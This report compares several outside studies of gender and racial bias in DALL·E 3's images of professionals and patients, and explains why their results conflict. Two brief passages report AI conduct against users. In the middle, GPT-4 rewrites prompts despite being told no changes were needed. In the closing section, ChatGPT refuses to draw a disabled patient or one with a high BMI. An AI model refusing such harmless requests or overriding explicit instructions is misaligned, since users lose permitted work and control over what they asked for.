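Nobody can now repeat OpenAI's test of DALL·E 3 through the company's own products. When 4o image generation became ChatGPT's standard image tool in March 2025, OpenAI kept DALL·E available through a separate GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for one purpose, as The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT* reported. Notebookcheck's *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30* (2026) reported the planned removal of that GPT, and OpenAI has since confirmed on its help pages that it is gone.

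ChatGPT may have stopped using DALL·E 3 earlier. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* (2026) says newer models had already replaced the technology behind that GPT. If so, images people made with it in its last months may not have come from DALL·E 3.

The date is clearer for developers, who lost access to DALL·E 3 through OpenAI on 12 May 2026, according to *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models. OpenAI had given notice the previous November. It has also set shutdown dates for two later models: 23 October 2026 for gpt-image-1, the developer version of 4o image generation, and 1 December 2026 for GPT Image 1.5. Researchers who saved DALL·E 3's images can still relabel them with better tools, but they can no longer try new prompts on the model through OpenAI.

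## What did outside tests find, and why do they disagree?

Researchers outside OpenAI also counted the people in DALL·E 3's images, and they got opposite results. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, requested 50 images for each of 30 professions, and women outnumbered men in 28 of the professions. Women made up 78% of the chief executives, 82% of the surgeons and 73% of the pilots. Gisselbaek, Berger-Estilita and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, requested 400 portraits of senior hospital executives. The executives looked male in 86.5% of the portraits and White in 94.5%, and all 100 chief executives were men.

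Five more tests are also divided. The images showed mostly women in *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Choi, Chung and Sun, 2026), which tested critical-care doctors, and in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025), which tested five common occupations. They showed mostly men in *The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025), which tested a wider range of jobs from Finnish labour statistics; in *Who Is to Blame for the Bias in Visualizations, ChatGPT or DALL-E?* (Spennemann, 2025), which tested librarians and curators; and in *DebiasPI*, which generated news illustrations.

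| Test | Access route | Date | Prompts | Images | Labelled by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammad and Sowah | Developer interface | Between February and August 2024 | "a Doctor", "a Teacher" and similar | About 1,500 | People | More women than men in 28 of 30 professions |
| Raza and colleagues | Developer interface | Not stated, probably 2025 | "A CEO in an office" and four similar | 50 | Four annotators | 64% women; 60–100% Asian, depending on occupation |
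| Choi and colleagues | Not stated | July–August 2024 | A critical-care physician for adults or children | 600 | Two authors | 78% women; 89% non-White |
| Leppälampi and colleagues | ChatGPT | March–April 2024 | "An image of a speech therapist" and similar | 311 usable | The authors | 13% women |
| Gisselbaek and colleagues | ChatGPT | October 2024 | The face of a hospital executive, in four roles | 400 | Two reviewers | 14% women; 94.5% White |
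| Spennemann | ChatGPT | Between May 2024 and March 2025 | A "typical" librarian or curator | 680 | The author | 28% women; 99% White |
| *DebiasPI* | Probably ChatGPT | By September 2024 | Headlines about unnamed people's success | 200 | People checked the results | 1.5% women; 90% of the men White |

All seven studies tested DALL·E 3. Spennemann's first article usually calls the model just "DALL-E", but *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations* (Spennemann, 2025) identifies the system that made that article's images as ChatGPT-4o with DALL·E 3. Hammad and Sowah give no test date, but they worked during Google's pause on Gemini's images of people, which began in February 2024 and, according to Gisselbaek and colleagues, ended in August.

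### The access route

The results differ by the product each team used. Both tests through the developer interface produced mostly women, while the tests through ChatGPT produced mostly men. OpenAI's own 2025 test also used a chat model, and its results were similarly skewed, at 86% male.

Choi and colleagues don't say which product they used. Their prompt began "Please generate", which reads like a message to a chatbot, but their results resemble those from the developer interface. They suggest that OpenAI's bias measures or unrepresentative training data might explain the surplus of women and non-White doctors, but tested neither idea.

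The results probably differ because the developer interface and ChatGPT rewrote prompts differently. On the developer interface, Hammad and Sowah saw GPT-4 rewrite "A Doctor" to describe a South Asian woman with a stethoscope. When they added that the prompt needed no changes, GPT-4 still rewrote it, describing a Middle Eastern man in his 40s. ChatGPT no longer had its diversity rule by then, so it was freer to leave such details out.

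Spennemann saved each picture together with its rewritten prompt. None of the 680 rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, and only seven of the pictures showed someone who didn't look White. So for these two professions, the racial skew came from the image model when ChatGPT didn't specify ethnicity.

Gender is more complicated, because ChatGPT sometimes named it and sometimes hinted at it through clothes:

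| What the rewritten prompt contained | Images | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| A man | 39 | 2 | 37 |
| "Female or male" | 52 | 24 | 28 |
| No gender, but a blazer | 104 | 5 | 99 |
| No gender, but other telling clothes | 33 | 15 | 18 |
| No gender and no such clothes | 412 | 104 | 308 |

Without any cue, DALL·E 3 drew a man 75% of the time. (Spennemann gives 84.9% in the text, which doesn't match the article's table.) About 70% of librarians and curators are women in the English-speaking countries Spennemann checked, so DALL·E 3 was not reproducing the workforce's gender balance.

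When a prompt mentioned a blazer, the image almost always showed a man. ChatGPT also put a blazer in 28.5% of its prompts for a separate set of 200 professional women, so the image model seems to have added the association between blazers and men.

When ChatGPT did name a gender, the picture matched in 74 of 79 cases. DALL·E 3 followed other details less reliably. In the follow-up, Spennemann checked 710 details that ChatGPT had specified, from name tags to hairstyles, and DALL·E 3 got 15.6% of them wrong. For age and hair, the error rate was 32.4%. ChatGPT-4o itself judged the ages in that study, so some of the apparent errors may be misjudgments. Even so, rewriting prompts seems to control gender well but age poorly.

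Spennemann's study covers only two professions, and one person did most of the labelling. The original request was for a "typical" librarian or curator, which may have invited a stereotype. However, the study is the only one of these to separate the rewriter's effect from the image model's.

None of these researchers ran the same prompts through both routes at the same time, so the access route explanation is well supported but still needs a direct test. Hammad and Sowah also didn't count the genders in GPT-4's rewrites. If GPT-4 named a gender every time, as in their two examples, it probably wrote "woman" for most of the 78% of generated chief executives who were women. An even choice between men and women would not have put women ahead in 28 of 30 professions, and it is unclear why GPT-4 would favour women.

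### Test dates

The ChatGPT results are consistent with the removal of the diversity rule, because every dated headcount from ChatGPT came after it. No outside test includes a comparable count from before the removal, so the size of the effect is unknown.

One team could have made the comparison. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images*, van Kolfschooten and Pilottin (2024) ran a set of health-care prompts in ChatGPT in December 2023, when circulating copies of the system prompt still contained the rule, and again in April 2024. But they published only images from April and didn't compare the two rounds systematically.

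Date alone can't explain why the routes gave different results. Choi and colleagues got mostly images of women in the summer of 2024, after one ChatGPT test that got mostly men and before another that did too. Raza and colleagues also got mostly women, probably in 2025, since they tested Google's Imagen 4 as well.

Leppälampi and colleagues offer a related explanation, which is reasonable, though they didn't test it. A system that plans four pictures together can make them differ, but one that starts afresh for each picture may produce the same result every time. They compared DALL·E 3 with Ideogram, another image generator, which made four pictures per prompt and drew women 53% of the time. ChatGPT had cut its output to one picture at a time, so they had to prompt it repeatedly.

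### Prompt wording

The tests also used very different prompts. A request for "a CEO" is less specific than one for the face of a hospital's chief executive officer, and a headline about someone's rise to success has associations of its own. Nobody has swapped the prompts between studies to see how much of the disagreement would disappear.

Within single studies, though, wording made a large difference. In *DebiasPI*, a plain request to illustrate 200 success stories produced 98.5% men. When the prompt included a list of races to choose from but didn't mention gender, the share of men fell to 54%. It was 71% with a list of genders and 56% with an explicit request for half men and half women. The later prompts also asked for one person facing forward, so the lists may not account for the whole change.

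Raza and colleagues added a more general instruction, to "ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch" and avoid stereotypes. The share of women rose from 70% to 100% among chief executives and from 60% to 100% among software engineers, but stayed near 30% among nurses. The Asian share of chief executives fell from 80% to 40%, but every software engineer now looked Asian.

Each of these percentages is based on only ten images. Even if the wording had no effect on images of chief executives, a gap as large as 70% versus 100% would appear by chance about one time in five. The instruction also didn't suit the method, because the published code requests one image at a time, so the system had no batch of images to vary. Raza and colleagues left Latino, Middle Eastern and other rarer labels out of their racial breakdown, which hides some of any variety in the images.

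### Sample sizes and labels

Small samples make some of the details unreliable, but chance can't explain the main conflict. Hammad and Sowah found women in 78% of 50 images of chief executives, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 65% to 87%. Gisselbaek and colleagues got no women in 100 attempts.

Labelling can't explain the conflicting results either. Gisselbaek and colleagues' two reviewers disagreed about gender in only one of 1,200 images from three models. They disagreed about race or ethnicity in 15%, which could affect a detailed breakdown but can't account for the gap between 94.5% White and 89% non-White.

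### The choice of benchmark

Hammad and Sowah compared their images with an even split between men and women. By that standard, DALL·E 3 was biased in every profession tested except drivers, architects and chemical engineers. Gisselbaek and colleagues compared theirs with American workforce figures, as did Choi and colleagues, while Leppälampi and colleagues used Finnish figures.

The same set of images can look balanced or biased depending on the benchmark. In Gisselbaek and colleagues' test, 46% of the chief nursing officers were men, which is close to parity but almost five times the actual share in American hospitals, 9.4%. In Hammad and Sowah's test, DALL·E 3 overrepresented women instead. It showed 73% of pilots as women, compared with 5.8% in the survey they cite.

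Leppälampi and colleagues' breakdown shows how far DALL·E 3 could miss both standards at once:

| Women's share of the occupation in Finland | Women's share of DALL·E 3's images |
|---|---|
| Over 90% | 46.8% |
| 60–90% | 8.9% |
| 40–60% | 3.2% |
| 10–40% | 0% |
| Under 10% | 1.8% |

Only four images were requested per occupation, so the figures for single jobs mean little, but each row pools about 15 to 20 occupations. The third row is the most informative because its workforce figures are close to parity and DALL·E 3 was far from both.

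The choice of benchmark can't explain why one team counted 78% women and another counted none, because a benchmark determines what counts as bias, not how many women are in the pictures.

### Two people in one picture

A balanced set of single portraits can hide a bias that appears when people are shown together. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) tested 20 stereotypically male jobs, such as sheriff and chief executive, and 20 stereotypically female ones, such as nurse and secretary. They had DALL·E 3 draw each worker alone, then draw one worker from each list side by side, in all 800 combinations of job and position. Paid online annotators labelled the people in the images as masculine or feminine.

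Wan and Chang's score is the percentage of people who match the stereotype minus the percentage who don't. It runs from −100 to 100, and an even split scores 0. Male-typed jobs scored −30 when the worker was alone, so about 65% of the carpenters, sheriffs and so on were women. In pairs, the same jobs scored 49.74, so about 75% of these workers were men. The score for female-typed jobs hardly changed, from 50 alone to 45 in pairs.

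DALL·E 3 may have tended to put one man and one woman in each picture. That would explain the mixed pairs, but not why the man usually had the male-typed job. The solo figures come from only three images per job, or 60 for each list, but a swing of 40 percentage points is too large for the small sample to explain.

Rank had a smaller effect. For pairs such as an accounting manager and an accounting assistant, the overall score was 18.98, compared with 4.62 for people drawn alone. When Wan and Chang added a sentence to the prompt saying that anyone could hold either role regardless of gender, the score fell to −11.12, meaning the pictures now leaned against the stereotype. For the ten most biased occupations, the same sentence only reduced the score from 92 to 26.

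Feedback worked better. A version of GPT-4 that could read images looked at a sample, described any bias it found and supplied extra guidance for the next attempt. This reduced the score for occupations from 47.38 to 2 and the score for rank to about 5. The test covered two genders and used prompts in English.

The relation between figures also matters in the two-panel pictures in *DebiasPI*. Skin tone lightened with success in 14 of them, including one where a Black school janitor becomes a White school superintendent. Because the prompts listed races to choose from, these pictures don't show how often DALL·E 3 would do this without such a list.

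### Main characters and bystanders

Ferreira's 80 pictures, which ChatGPT-4o made with DALL·E 3, show a similar divide between main subjects and background figures. Women were the main subject in only four pictures, all of poets, but appeared in the background of 60. All 20 pastors and all 20 judges were White men. The only poet who didn't look White was performing at a "cultural festival".

Ferreira suggests that long, detailed prompts got around OpenAI's measures for producing varied people. A simpler possibility is that there was little to get around, because the paper dates from June 2024, when ChatGPT no longer had the diversity rule. Ferreira didn't run short prompts on the same system, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. The study is exploratory, and Ferreira labelled all the images alone.

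Specifying people's gender and race in the prompt didn't always help. Ferreira asked for ten pastors at a conference, seven men and three women, and specified their races. DALL·E 3 drew 21 adults, 16 of them recognisably men and three women.

Expression and age also differed by gender. In Leppälampi and colleagues' pictures, 67% of the women were smiling, compared with 28% of the men. Occupation explains some of this gap, but even in occupations where most workers are women, 72% of the women were smiling and 40% of the men were. Sixty of the 272 men had wrinkles or grey hair, but only one of the 39 women did. The percentages for women are rough because there were so few of them.

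### Patients and disability

Most tests of DALL·E 3 covered pictures of people at work. Van Kolfschooten and Pilottin also examined pictures of people receiving care, requesting four for each prompt. The cancer patients in ChatGPT's pictures were all White women, usually seated and wearing a headscarf. The patients with diabetes were all White and mostly men. The people in elderly care were always sitting down and looking up at whoever was helping them.

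The images of staff also followed familiar stereotypes. Nurses were women holding patients' hands, but adding the word "critical" to the prompt produced a man doing more technical work. Department heads and dentists were men, and the dentists' assistants were women. When prompted for medical students, ChatGPT described a South Asian man and a Caucasian woman in the accompanying text, but the picture showed two Asian men.

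The authors intended these pictures as illustrations, not measurements. Four images can't establish a rate, and the authors interpreted the results themselves. Their evidence on disability is even weaker, because they report that physically disabled patients were always men in wheelchairs when ChatGPT had produced only one such image, in December 2023. By April 2024 it refused the request under its content policy, and it also refused to draw a patient with a body mass index above 30. Counting the people in generated images misses these refusals.
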